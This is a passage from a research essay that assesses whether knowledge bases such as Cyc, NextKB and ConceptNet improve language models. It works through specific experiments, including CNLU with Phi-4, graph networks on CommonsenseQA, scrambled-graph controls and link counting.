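These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of Cyc. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors, and they report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Arguments that long need extremely reliable rules. Geometry's rules have no exceptions, which helps explain why training data generated from rules has worked there.

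The calculation may be too pessimistic, because a chain with a false step can still end in a true statement. Cyc also compares competing arguments and prefers the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque at home. But most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so the false specific rule would override the true general one. The false rule would also produce the same mistake for every resident, and a model is more likely to learn a mistake that appears thousands of times than one that appears once.

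Filtering training text has a different limit, because Cyc works without its general theorem prover. In a footnote about "something we don't often talk about", Lenat wrote that the prover had been timing out for decades before his team switched it off, about ten years before he wrote the footnote. The only effect of switching it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

Cyc can therefore find only the arguments that its specialised reasoners can reach. If they find nothing against a sentence, the sentence may be true, Cyc may lack the relevant rule, or the reasoners may be unable to reach the argument. A filter could remove sentences that Cyc refutes, but it could not guarantee that the rest are true. Faster computers would not remove this limit entirely. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows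 from given premises, and CycL is more expressive than first-order logic. The limit matters less when Cyc is used to write training text, because a useful selection of conclusions is enough.

### The 2025 plan for an open knowledge resource

Lenat and Marcus wanted to connect language models to the existing Cyc. In 2025 more than 50 researchers met at a workshop of AAAI, a leading AI conference, to discuss a new resource with similar goals. Chaudhri and colleagues set out the resulting plan.

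They argue that curated knowledge works better than learning from data when the rules are already available, when users need high accuracy and transparency, or when clarity is essential, as in teaching. Income tax is a strong example, because the law defines the right answer and a taxpayer may have to show which rule produced it. Their arithmetic example is weaker. They write that people easily beat ChatGPT at arithmetic because people learn rules, but they rely on a 2023 study, and a chatbot can pass the sum to a calculator. They also point to robotics, where developers start from scratch on each project to build the everyday knowledge their machines need.

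Hanson's prediction that others would import Cyc depended on their being able to translate its contents. Chaudhri and colleagues report that this is still difficult. Knowledge written in one formal language usually can't be converted to another, whereas software can convert a picture between file formats with little or no loss.

One reason is that the languages use different logics. "People love their children" is true by default in CycL, but OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the web, has no default rules. If someone copies the rule into OWL unchanged, one parent who does not love their child creates a contradiction. Vocabularies also differ. Chaudhri and colleagues note that "contains" means different things in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". If one knowledge base uses a single relation for both and another uses two, a translator has to work out which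 meaning each entry has. The researchers suggest a common standard for exchanging knowledge between formal languages, as already exists for OWL.

They base the resource on Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained AI models. Engineers would be able to install a module of knowledge with one command and try out its reasoning online. Each statement would be written in a formal language more expressive than a knowledge graph, and would come with its source and the context in which it applies. Language models would help draft the entries, and people would check them. A nonprofit foundation would run the project under a permissive open-source licence, because they think restricted access kept Cyc out of many other systems. They suggest language models as one of the first uses.

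The paper offers a programme but no test results. One measure of the resource would be whether it improves performance on practical tasks, and those tasks need to be chosen carefully. The Winograd schema challenge tested for common sense with sentences much like Lenat's pair about the police and the demonstrators. Chaudhri and colleagues note that programs now do well on the challenge without the explicit common sense it was meant to test, which they treat as a weakness of the test.

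## OpenCyc and a language model in one system

The closest published work to what Lenat and Marcus proposed used only a small part of Cyc. In 2002 Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free public extract, and researchers at Northwestern University later built their own knowledge base from it. They then combined it with a language model and measured how well the resulting system understood sentences about science.

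### NextKB and Companion

The Northwestern knowledge base, NextKB, combines OpenCyc's ontology with several dictionaries made for computers. One of them, FrameNet, lists the roles in typical situations, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a sale. Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group also added its own material on space, vision and physical processes (*NextKB*). Anyone may reuse NextKB if they give credit, which is close to what Chaudhri and colleagues want for their new resource.

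*Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Nakos and Forbus, 2024) reports that NextKB has over 700,000 facts in about 1,300 microtheories, along with just over 3,000 rules. Some of the facts are general, such as (genls Cat Mammal), which means that every cat is a mammal. An inference engine that also has (isa Nero-TheCat Cat) can conclude that Nero is a mammal. But NextKB has very few rules of thumb like "happy people smile", which make up most of the full Cyc.

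The group uses NextKB in Companion, a research system intended to learn, reason and interact as people do. Companion has its own inference engine, which relies heavily on analogy. One version is a chatbot on Microsoft Teams that answers questions about courses, staff and events in Northwestern's computer science department. It collects facts from the department's website every night and labels each one with its source and time, a record that a language model's weights don't contain. If an event no longer appears on a page, Companion deletes the fact unless another source still supports it.

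In an earlier project, Companion read 2,679 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and turned sentences like "Male deer have antlers" into formulas. It used BERT, an early language model from Google, to filter out errors. Nakos and Forbus report that this produced 976 facts with a precision of 71.4 percent, so about 280 were wrong.

### Why the model does not write the formulas

A more direct method would be to train a language model to translate English into NextKB's formulas. Lian and Forbus (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*, give three reasons for not doing this:

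- NextKB has over 80,000 concepts and 20,000 predicates, so the model would need a huge number of example translations.
- People add to an ontology bit by bit, while language models learn in large batches.
- When a rule-based translator makes a mistake, its builders can find the faulty rule or dictionary entry and correct it.

The size of the ontology is a difficulty, because nobody could guess its conventions from ordinary English. "Joe likes apples", for example, might become (likesType Joe (FruitFn AppleTree)), which describes apples as the fruit of an apple tree. But a model doesn't have to learn these conventions in training, because retrieval could supply the relevant entries, including new ones, along with sample translations. The argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. People can inspect a formula that a language model wrote, but they cannot trace an error back to one rule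 and fix that rule.

Lian and Forbus therefore kept the group's rule-based translator, CNLU, and gave the language model two supporting jobs.

### Rewriting sentences and borrowing meanings

The sentences came from QuaRTz, a public set of 3,864 questions, each with a sentence stating the cause and effect needed to answer it. One of the sentences is "When particles move more slowly, temperature is lower and an object feels cooler". The system should turn it into:

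(Speed −) (Temperature −)

The minus signs mean that both quantities go down. Companion's wider purpose is to reason from such relationships. Given that a gas's temperature rises and falls with the speed of its particles, it can infer without any numbers that the gas cools when the particles slow down.

CNLU's dictionary connects words to concepts in NextKB. For example, the entry for "cooler" describes a comparison in which one thing has a lower temperature than another. CNLU fails when its grammar cannot handle a sentence or its dictionary has no suitable entry for a word. Phi-4, a fairly small language model from Microsoft, helped with both problems.

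Phi-4 rewrote each sentence in a fixed pattern. For example, a sentence about cooling a gas became "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles" and a similar sentence about their energy. These are poor English, but they are easier for CNLU to parse.

When a comparative adjective had no suitable entry, the system looked for a related word whose meaning it could use. For "denser" it could use "dense", which NextKB already connects to density. For "closer" it could use the opposite, "farther", which leads to distance. Phi-4 supplied the opposites and checked whether the related word's meaning fitted the sentence. If an electromagnet gets stronger, for example, "stronger" refers to force, not expertise. Phi-4 also determined whether the adjective meant more or less of the quantity.

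Working through 282 QuaRTz sentences in this way produced 28 new dictionary entries, all of which Lian and Forbus considered reasonable. They then tested the system on 81 other sentences.

### The scores

Each quantity in the expected answer earns a weight of 1 for a correct match, 0.5 for a near match and 0 for a miss. It earns the same weight again if the direction of change is also right. The overall score for a sentence is:

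(sum of weights + sum of weights with the right direction) / (2 × number of expected quantities)

Lian and Forbus give the example of a sentence about squeezing a gas into a smaller volume, which leaves its particles less space. The expected answer is (Volume −) (SpatialQuantity −). Suppose a system answers (Volume −) (Size −). Volume earns 1, Size earns 0.5 as a near match, and both directions are right:

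(1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / (2 × 2) = 0.75

If the system had answered that size goes up, the score would have been 0.625. Listing extra quantities costs nothing.

The results below are average scores out of 100 across the test sentences. The middle column includes only sentences in which the system matched at least one quantity.

| System | Expected quantities found | Direction right for matched quantities | Overall |
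|---|---|---|---|
| CNLU alone | 16.05 | 90.00 | 11.78 |
| CNLU with new dictionary entries | 22.33 | 91.05 | 17.44 |
| CNLU with rephrased sentences | 26.60 | 94.44 | 22.62 |
| CNLU with both | 34.67 | 90.76 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 95.21 | 87.88 |

The overall scores in the four CNLU rows are two to four points lower than the other columns suggest, and Lian and Forbus do not explain why. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking.

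With both the new entries and Phi-4's rewriting, CNLU's score rose by 19 points, slightly more than the sum of the gains from each alone. This may be because the rewritten sentences contain more of the comparative adjectives that the new entries cover. But Phi-4 alone scored 57 points higher than the best combination. CNLU usually got the direction right once it had found a quantity, but it missed most of the quantities. It could not yet handle "more" and "less" well before a noun, where they often appear in QuaRTz. Some of Phi-4's rewriting also did harm. For example, Phi-4 turned "More people need more resources", which CNLU could already read, into "People that are more in number need more resources than people".

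The language model helped the knowledge base, but none of the five versions used NextKB to give Phi-4 a fact or check its answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether OpenCyc's contents would help a language model. It does show that relying on a translator with narrow coverage can lose information. Phi-4 could identify most of the quantities by itself, but most of them were lost when its rewritten sentences had to pass through CNLU.

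### Lian and Forbus's defence of the combination

Lian and Forbus point out that QuaRTz had been on the web since its publication, so Phi-4 had very likely seen it in training. The concern is reasonable, especially since QuaRTz includes notes on which properties each question compares. But the same exposure may also have helped Phi-4 rewrite the sentences for CNLU, and exposure would have to explain a very large gap. Testing on newly written sentences would settle the question and take little work.

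They also note that Phi-4's terms often have no direct counterpart in NextKB. Companion can reason with NextKB's concept Speed, but Phi-4 produces only the word "speed", which somebody still has to connect to the concept before an inference engine can use it. Phi-4 also had the easier task, because it could choose any suitable word. A fairer comparison would try to convert Phi-4's terms into NextKB's and count the successes. The system already used Phi-4 to judge whether a concept in NextKB fitted a word, so the same method might work here.

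NextKB might help Phi-4 avoid some of its errors. For example, Phi-4 combined three effects into a single term, "speed-erosion-availability-water", in one answer. NextKB's list of quantities has no such entry, so a program could have rejected the answer and prompted Phi-4 to try again. Lian and Forbus did not include this step, which would have been a small test of Lenat and Marcus's checking proposal.

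Another error is debatable. For the sentence "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster", the expected cause was the age of the Earth. Phi-4 answered convection and received no credit, because convection is a process rather than a quantity. But the sentence presents faster convection as the cause, so many readers would consider Phi-4's answer at least half right.

### Giving Claude the ontology

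*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with OntoAgentic AI, a system in which a language model works directly with an ontology to extend a hand-built knowledge base. The system does not use Cyc. Its ontology has about 9,000 concepts and took three decades to build, and its dictionary covers about 30,000 word meanings. The ontology limits how concepts can combine. For example, only a human can prepare food, and what they prepare has to be edible.

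The researchers used short instructions for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. Their rule-based language analyser found six unknown words, two missing meanings and one compound, "power panel", that it could not interpret properly. Claude 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, could consult the ontology, the dictionary and 1,780 checked translations. It proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, one for power panels and one for amperage.

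The word "holder" is an example of how the ontology helped. One step in the instructions is to insert the fuse into the holder, and the ontology requires the destination of an insertion to be a physical object or a place. Claude found that the similar word "receptacle" was already connected to the concept of a container, so it defined a holder as a container for holding something.

Claude did all this without special training on the ontology, which weakens the Northwestern group's argument that a model would need massive amounts of training data. But NextKB has about nine times as many concepts, and Claude proposed dictionary entries rather than full translations of sentences.

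All of the proposals passed the system's automatic checks, but these checks can miss mistakes, just as Cyc's type rules can. Claude connected "fuse" to the existing concept of a circuit breaker, with some added restrictions, and the new concept of a power panel then listed circuit breakers among its parts. People can reset a tripped circuit breaker, but they have to replace a blown fuse, which is what the instructions are about. Nirenburg and colleagues write that Claude carried out every step in this experiment, apparently including the checks on its own proposals. They did not measure accuracy on a larger set of texts or try the same task without the ontology, so the experiment shows only that the method can work.

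### The public record of the full Cyc

Neither experiment used the full Cyc, because it belongs to Cycorp. Marcus wrote in his obituary of Lenat that this was Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view.

OpenCyc was a public version of part of Cyc. *Fare Thee Well, OpenCyc* (Bergman, 2017) reports that it was downloaded at least 60,000 times and that its last version, from 2012, had about 239,000 concepts. Cycorp withdrew it without notice in March 2017, saying that it had "proved to be more confusing than it was helpful" because people mixed it up with other versions of Cyc. Bergman suspected that the withdrawal was also related to the failure of Lucid, the company that was trying to sell Cyc to businesses. Lucid had failed a year earlier, after investments of hundreds of millions of dollars never arrived. Third parties still had copies of OpenCyc, and much of its content survives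 in NextKB.

Bergman had used OpenCyc in his own knowledge graph, KBpedia, and his experience is relevant to Hanson's prediction that other projects would import Cyc. He kept many of OpenCyc's hierarchies, which record that one thing is a kind of another. But he replaced the whole upper level of the ontology because he disagreed with how Cyc treated basic categories such as events, actions and situations.

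Cycorp also had a fuller edition for researchers, ResearchCyc, and the Northwestern group used its contents for many years. In 2017 the company planned to keep supporting it, but it is unclear whether researchers can still obtain it.

Cycorp advertises a knowledge base of more than 25 million axioms and 1.5 million concepts. It sells Cyc for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. One of its sample rules is that pinching a conduit raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream. The rule applies to blood vessels, oil pipes and drinking straws, and would fit well in QuaRTz. Cycorp's descriptions of its company and platform contain no test results or references to language models.

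News reports about Cyc's commercial work offer anecdotes rather than measurements. In 2016 MIT Technology Review described Cyc flagging a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. The inference is sensible, but in a large bank it would also connect thousands of innocent pairs, and the report gives no false-alarm rate.

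Yuxi Liu, who writes essays on the history of AI, published a long, critical history of Cyc in April 2025. He estimates that the project cost $200 million and concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. He also thinks Cycorp's secrecy and isolation made matters worse. This is a strong criticism of Lenat's original goal, but it does not settle whether Cyc's rules could help a language model, because a collection of rules can be useful to another system without ever becoming intelligent itself.

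A brief search found no test from 2023 to 2026 that used Cyc's contents to train, inform or check a language model, though one may exist. This is different from finding a test in which a model given Cyc's rules did no better than a control. Perhaps nobody with access to Cyc has run such a test, or Cycorp has run one and kept the results private.

The lack of published results still counts slightly against Cyc, because a company would have good reason to announce a success. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance of seeing a published success if Cyc's rules really helped, and a 5 percent chance of seeing a mistaken one if they did not. Someone who began with a 50 percent belief that the rules help should then lower it to about 42 percent:

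(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

The two chances are invented, and since Cycorp publishes so little, the real effect may be even smaller.

Outsiders could run part of the missing test with NextKB, which is free to download. They could turn its facts into sentences, fine-tune a model on them, and compare it with one trained on the same number of sentences made from scrambled facts. But they would learn little from a poor result about the rules that only Cycorp has.

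## ConceptNet and commonsense question answering

Researchers have run many of the experiments with ConceptNet that nobody has published for Cyc. ConceptNet is a free knowledge graph about the everyday meanings of words. Between about 2014 and 2022, several groups added it, or similar resources, to language systems and measured the difference. Those systems were small by current standards, so their scores are out of date, but some of the studies included control tests that are still informative.

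### What ConceptNet contains

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected simple facts from volunteers. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases in many languages. Typical links record that a wheel is part of a car and that a net is used for catching fish. Some links came from online games designed to collect common knowledge, and others from OpenCyc's hierarchy of kinds and WordNet, a database in which experts grouped English words by meaning. The largest source by far was Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, with 18.1 million links. A program extracted these from the dictionary's pages, so ConceptNet is only partly hand-built.

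All of this knowledge has to fit into triples that use 36 core relations, such as PartOf, UsedFor, CapableOf and AtLocation. Cyc can apply its rule that people love their children to a particular parent and daughter, but ConceptNet could only link the word "parent" to a phrase like "love child". Its entries are also words rather than precise concepts. "Lead" is a single entry that covers both the metal and what a guide does, although ConceptNet can mark some uses as nouns or verbs. This ambiguity would make a logical proof unreliable, but using words makes ConceptNet easy to connect to ordinary text, because a program only has to look them up.

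The common-sense part of ConceptNet is much smaller than 21 million links. Nguyen and Razniewski (2021), in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, kept only the English entries for 13 common-sense relations, which left 207,210. Human judges rated 93.6 percent of a sample as typically true, but coverage was much worse. ConceptNet matched only 2.3 percent of some 22,600 sentences people had written about 638 familiar concepts. Even the loosest matching, which gave this figure, was strict, since the best of the six collections they compared reached only 9 percent. But gaps are easy to find. For example, the only location ConceptNet gave for a rabbit was a meadow.

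### Moving word vectors closer together

Before Transformers became common, many language programs gave each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in text. "Rug" can end up close to "sofa" because both occur in descriptions of living rooms, even though "carpet" is nearer to "rug" in meaning. *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* (Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues, 2014) introduced retrofitting, which corrects such vectors after training by moving a word's vector toward the vectors of words that a knowledge base links to it.

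Let q̂ᵢ be the original vector of word i and qᵢ its new one. Retrofitting looks for the new vectors that make this total as small as possible:

Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² ]

The inner sum runs over the words j that link to i. The first term grows as a word moves away from where the text put it, and the second grows with its distance from the linked words. The weights α and β set the balance. If all the other words stay still, the best place for word i is a weighted average:

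qᵢ = ( αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ ) / ( αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ )

Suppose "rug" starts at (4, 0) and links to "carpet" at (2, 2) and "mat" at (0, 4). Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and each β to 1 divided by the number of linked words, here ½. The update is:

[ (4, 0) + ½ (2, 2) + ½ (0, 4) ] / (1 + ½ + ½) = (5, 3) / 2 = (2.5, 1.5)

With these weights, the word always moves to the point halfway between its original position and the average of its neighbours. The distance from "rug" to "carpet" falls from about 2.8 to 0.7. The program then updates the next word, and the vectors settle after about ten passes through the vocabulary.

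Faruqui and colleagues tried this on a widely used set of vectors that Google had trained on 100 billion words of news. On 80 synonym questions from an English-language exam, links between synonyms in the hand-built WordNet raised the score from 85.3 to 94.6 percent. Using links from the Paraphrase Database instead raised the score to 96.0 percent, and that database most often gave the largest improvement across all their tests. A program had compiled it by pairing words, such as "jailed" and "imprisoned", that translators render with the same foreign word.

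Retrofitting could also make word vectors worse. Using WordNet synonyms lowered the score on questions about grammatical patterns, such as how "walking" relates to "walked", from 73.9 to 60.3 percent. Pulling words toward their synonyms disturbed the regular spacing between verb forms that the vectors had learned from text.

### Numberbatch at SemEval 2017

Speer and colleagues built ConceptNet Numberbatch by using an extended form of retrofitting to combine ConceptNet with two sets of vectors learned from text. It also covers words that appear in ConceptNet but have no vector from text. For these words, α is 0, so the new vector depends entirely on the neighbours. Retrofitting ignores the label on a link, so an Antonym link would pull "hot" and "cold" together. A later version leaves such links out.

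Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017), in *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*, entered that version in an international contest for language software. The task was to rate how similar two words are, either within one of five languages or across two of them. Entries were scored on their agreement with human ratings, with a maximum of 1. Numberbatch came first in both parts, scoring 0.743 within languages and 0.754 across them. The organisers' baseline scored 0.598 in each.

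That lead is only a rough measure of ConceptNet's value. The baseline also combined text with a knowledge base, and Numberbatch could guess a vector for an unknown word in several ways, such as using the vector of an English word with the same spelling. Without these fallbacks it scored 0.641 and 0.649, so they account for about two-thirds of the lead.

The results for individual languages are better evidence. All the text behind the vectors was English, so without the fallbacks a Spanish or Italian word could get a vector only through ConceptNet's links. The system still scored 0.611 in Spanish and 0.606 in Italian, which means the links carried real information. This information was mainly translations, such as "perro" meaning "dog", which a dictionary could supply and which have little to do with common sense.

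On tests in English, Numberbatch correctly answered 56.1 percent of 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with 48.6 percent for the best vectors learned from text alone. It scored 59.4 percent at choosing the sensible ending for a short story, but vectors without ConceptNet did about as well. Speer and colleagues pointed out that their method only compared the topics of the words and could not represent how one event leads to another.

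Transformers soon made fixed vectors much less important. They compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, so "lead" gets different vectors in "lead pipe" and "lead singer". Researchers who wanted to use ConceptNet then needed another way to connect it to language models.

### CommonsenseQA, a test made from ConceptNet

Most of them measured success on CommonsenseQA, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built from ConceptNet itself. They took a concept and three others that share the same relation to it. For "river", these were "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which ConceptNet lists as located at a river. A paid worker then wrote three questions, one for each of the three as the answer. One question asks where you can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet, and the answer is a bridge. The worker added a fourth choice from ConceptNet and made up a fifth.

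The finished test had 12,247 questions. People answered 88.9 percent correctly, while BERT-large, one of the best language models of the time, reached 55.9 percent after training on the test's practice questions.

Because of this design, ConceptNet always contains the main concept of each question and a link from it to the right answer. These links don't reveal the answer, since at least four of the five choices have one. Someone who knew only which choices were linked could rule out at most the made-up choice, raising the chance of a correct guess from 20 to 25 percent. The worker supplied the details that decide the question, such as standing and staying dry. Even so, a gain on CommonsenseQA is weak evidence of how much ConceptNet would help with questions from elsewhere, for which it may have no relevant entries.

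### Passing messages through the graph

QA-GNN, a system from Stanford University, shows how a whole region of ConceptNet can influence an answer. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, joined the graph to RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights. The system scores each answer choice separately:

1. It finds the words of the question and the answer in ConceptNet and collects the concepts on paths of up to two links between them. For a question about a crab with the answer "salt water", these include "sea" and "ocean".
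2. Many of the collected concepts are irrelevant, so RoBERTa estimates how well each one fits the question, and the system keeps the best 200.
3. It adds one more point to the graph, which stands for the question and answer together, and links it to the concepts they mention. This point starts with RoBERTa's vector for the text.
4. A graph neural network, a network that works on points and links, passes messages between neighbours for five rounds.
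5. A small network combines RoBERTa's vector with the results from the graph into a single score. The choice with the highest score wins.

In each round, the vector h of a point t changes as follows:

new hₜ = old hₜ + f( Σₛ αₛₜ mₛₜ )

Here mₛₜ is the message from neighbour s, which depends on the neighbour's vector and the type of link between the two nodes. The weight αₛₜ sets how much the message counts, and f is a small network. After one round, information about "crab" has reached "sea", and after two rounds it can reach "salt water". Training adjusts the graph network and RoBERTa together, using questions with known answers.

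QA-GNN compresses the text into one vector before combining it with the graph. *GreaseLM* (Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2022) instead passes information between the text and the graph repeatedly. It adds a special token to the text and a special node to the graph. In each upper layer, a small network combines the vectors of this token and node, then splits the result into an updated vector for each. The next layer spreads this information to the other words and concepts.

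The scores below are percentages of correct answers. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science, with questions such as whether jeans or a steel spoon would let more heat through. For that test, all the systems started from a version of RoBERTa that also received relevant science facts as text.

| Added to RoBERTa | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.7 | 78.4 |
| GconAttn, an earlier graph method | 68.6 | 71.8 |
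| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| GreaseLM | 74.2 | 84.8 |

The gains of roughly five points are several times larger than the variation between training runs on CommonsenseQA. GconAttn, in the second row, used the same graph and also made the system bigger, but it didn't improve the score on one test and lowered it on the other. Neither extra parameters nor access to ConceptNet is therefore enough to guarantee a gain.

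Yasunaga and colleagues also believed that QA-GNN was good at structured reasoning, particularly with negation. On questions containing words like "not", it scored 58.8 percent, against 54.2 for RoBERTa alone. But this 4.6-point gain is about the same as its 4.7-point gain on all questions, so the graph did not make negation less of a handicap. Earlier graph methods had helped even less with these questions.

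### Scrambling the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, ran control tests on two systems that came before QA-GNN, both built on a small BERT model. They trained each system with the real graph, froze the system, then altered every link in the graph and tested again. In one version they swapped relation labels between links. In others they redirected links to unrelated concepts, or deleted all but ten links in the graph.

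They also trained a program to choose new labels for the links. They rewarded it for keeping the system's answers correct while requiring it to pick labels that made the facts implausible. For example, it changed "print is the opposite of handwritten" to "print does not desire handwritten."

These are the results for the stronger system, MHGRN:

| Graph during the test | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
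|---|---|---|
| None (a model trained without a graph) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Real ConceptNet | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Labels swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Links redirected | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Labels chosen by the trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph's output replaced by zeros | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the facts in the graph hardly mattered. The system kept almost all of its six-point gain with nearly every link deleted, and more than four points with zeros in place of the graph's output. Training with a graph attached must have improved the rest of the system in a way that had little to do with looking up facts. The extra network may have changed how BERT trained, or that training run may have gone better by chance.

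On CommonsenseQA, simple scrambling eliminated the gain. Raman and colleagues emphasised that systems could keep their accuracy with a badly corrupted graph, but on this test only the trained program's changes preserved any of the gain, and they preserved just over half. The program changed only the labels and left every link in place. "Print" and "handwritten" stayed connected, which may have been what the system needed. A graph with labels that look absurd to a person can still hold useful information about which concepts are related.

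The drop on CommonsenseQA shows that the system relied on the graph. It is weaker evidence of how much the knowledge helped, because a scrambled graph is unlike the frozen network's training data, and that alone may lower its score. This mismatch could explain why some versions scored below the model that never had a graph. A stricter control would train a second system on a scrambled graph from the beginning. Fu and colleagues later ran a similar control with irrelevant facts and found that most of the gain remained in the systems they tested.

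Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths through the graph to which MHGRN had given the most weight on questions it answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the real ConceptNet averaged about 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters often disagreed, but scores this low are a reason to suspect that paths that make sense to a reader, like the one with the crab and the sea, are exceptions.

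### Counting the links

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed parts of the graph networks to see what the networks were doing. They could discard the vectors that represent individual concepts without losing accuracy. They then built a much simpler replacement, in which each link carries a single number between 0 and 1. The number depends on the relation and on whether the link's two ends come from the question or the answer. The system adds the sum of these numbers to RoBERTa's score.

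Suppose that, after training, an AtLocation link is worth 0.9 and a RelatedTo link 0.2. RoBERTa alone gives "valley" 2.5 and "bridge" 2.0. "Valley" has one RelatedTo link to the question's concepts, and "bridge" has one AtLocation link and two RelatedTo links:

- valley: 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7
- bridge: 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.3

The links have changed the answer to "bridge". (The numbers are invented, and the real system makes two rounds of additions.) This counter does not use the names of the concepts, so it would give the same total to a rabbit warren and a chicken coop if they had the same types of links to the question.

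Graph Soft Counter had about 3,000 parameters, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network, but it scored higher, reaching 74.5 percent on CommonsenseQA and 86.7 percent on OpenBookQA. Even a small network given only a count of each type of link scored 74.1 percent on CommonsenseQA.

This undermines the idea that the elaborate networks scored well because they reasoned step by step through the graph. Perhaps they can reason that way, but these tests did not require it. ConceptNet still helped, since the counter depends on ConceptNet's links and relation types and, if anything, improves on RoBERTa alone by more than QA-GNN does. The improvement came from evidence that an answer is closely connected to the question, which is a rather shallow use of millions of facts.

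Wang and colleagues did not run the counter on a scrambled graph. They also took the scores for RoBERTa without a graph from the QA-GNN paper, so their own training settings may account for part of the gain. These gaps matter most on OpenBookQA, where the counter added eight points from links alone, while Raman and colleagues found that an older system hardly needed the links. Training the counter on random links with the same settings would show whether its gain depends on the real ones. This would take little compute because the counter has so few adjustable numbers.

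### Turning triples into practice questions

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) used the facts as training text instead of using a graph network. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, they turned triples into multiple-choice questions. For example, the triple (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) became "losing weight is for", with the choices "being healthier", "embedded software" and "buying things in store". The wrong choices came from other triples with the same relation.

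They made about 157,000 training questions from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata combined, and 535,000 from ATOMIC, a knowledge base about everyday events. They trained RoBERTa-large on one set or the other, then tested it on five existing benchmarks without training it on any of their questions. These include SocialIQA, which covers social situations, and PhysicalIQA, which covers practical physics. In aNLI, the model chooses what happened in the middle of a story, and WinoGrande has pronoun puzzles like Lenat's pair about the police and the demonstrators.

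| RoBERTa's extra training | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | PhysicalIQA | aNLI | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 47.3 | 67.6 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| Questions from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata | 67.9 | 54.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.4 |
| The same facts as plain sentences | 57.3 | 49.3 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| Questions from ATOMIC | 64.2 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| Each test's own practice questions | 78.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 85.6 | 79.3 |

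The largest gain from the ConceptNet mixture, 23 points, is on the test made from ConceptNet. On the other four tests, the gain ranges from about 2 to 7.5 points. On SocialIQA, which was made from ATOMIC, the ATOMIC questions helped twice as much as the ConceptNet mixture. A knowledge base helps most on a test that shares its subject matter.

But shared subject matter cannot explain all of the improvement. ATOMIC was not used to make CommonsenseQA, yet training on questions made from it raised the CommonsenseQA score by 19 points. When the model was trained on ATOMIC's facts as plain sentences instead, the score fell slightly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at comparing answers and choosing the most sensible one. RoBERTa had been trained to fill in missing words, and may have needed further training to use knowledge it already had. The missing control is training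 on questions in the same format about something unrelated, such as the capitals of countries. If that raised the scores almost as much, the common-sense facts would account for little of the improvement.

Gaps in the knowledge bases also limited the method. Ma and colleagues treated a choice as wrong if no triple supported it, but a missing triple often means that nobody entered the fact. One generated question asked what a person can do, and all three choices were possible. In a sample of the questions, people chose the intended answer only about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only the questions that were hard for a model, they kept many of these flawed questions. For questions generated from ATOMIC, this filtering lowered the CommonsenseQA score from 64.2 to 46.4, close to RoBERTa's starting score.

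### Larger models without a graph

Larger language models were already catching up during this work. UnifiedQA, with 11 billion weights and no knowledge graph, scored 79.1 percent on the official CommonsenseQA test, while RoBERTa with QA-GNN scored 76.1. On OpenBookQA, however, Wang and colleagues' link counter beat UnifiedQA using a language model one-thirtieth the size of UnifiedQA. ConceptNet could thus make up for some of what a small model had not learned from text. This might still be useful for a model that has to run on a phone, but it matters less when a developer can use a larger one.

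The gains from ConceptNet described here all come from models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are poor evidence that a current model would benefit. CommonsenseQA is also no longer a good test of this. Its questions have been public since 2018 and may be in newer models' training data, and people disagree with the answer key on about one question in nine. A better experiment would use new questions and compare a current model's answers when it is given the real graph, a scrambled graph, and no graph.

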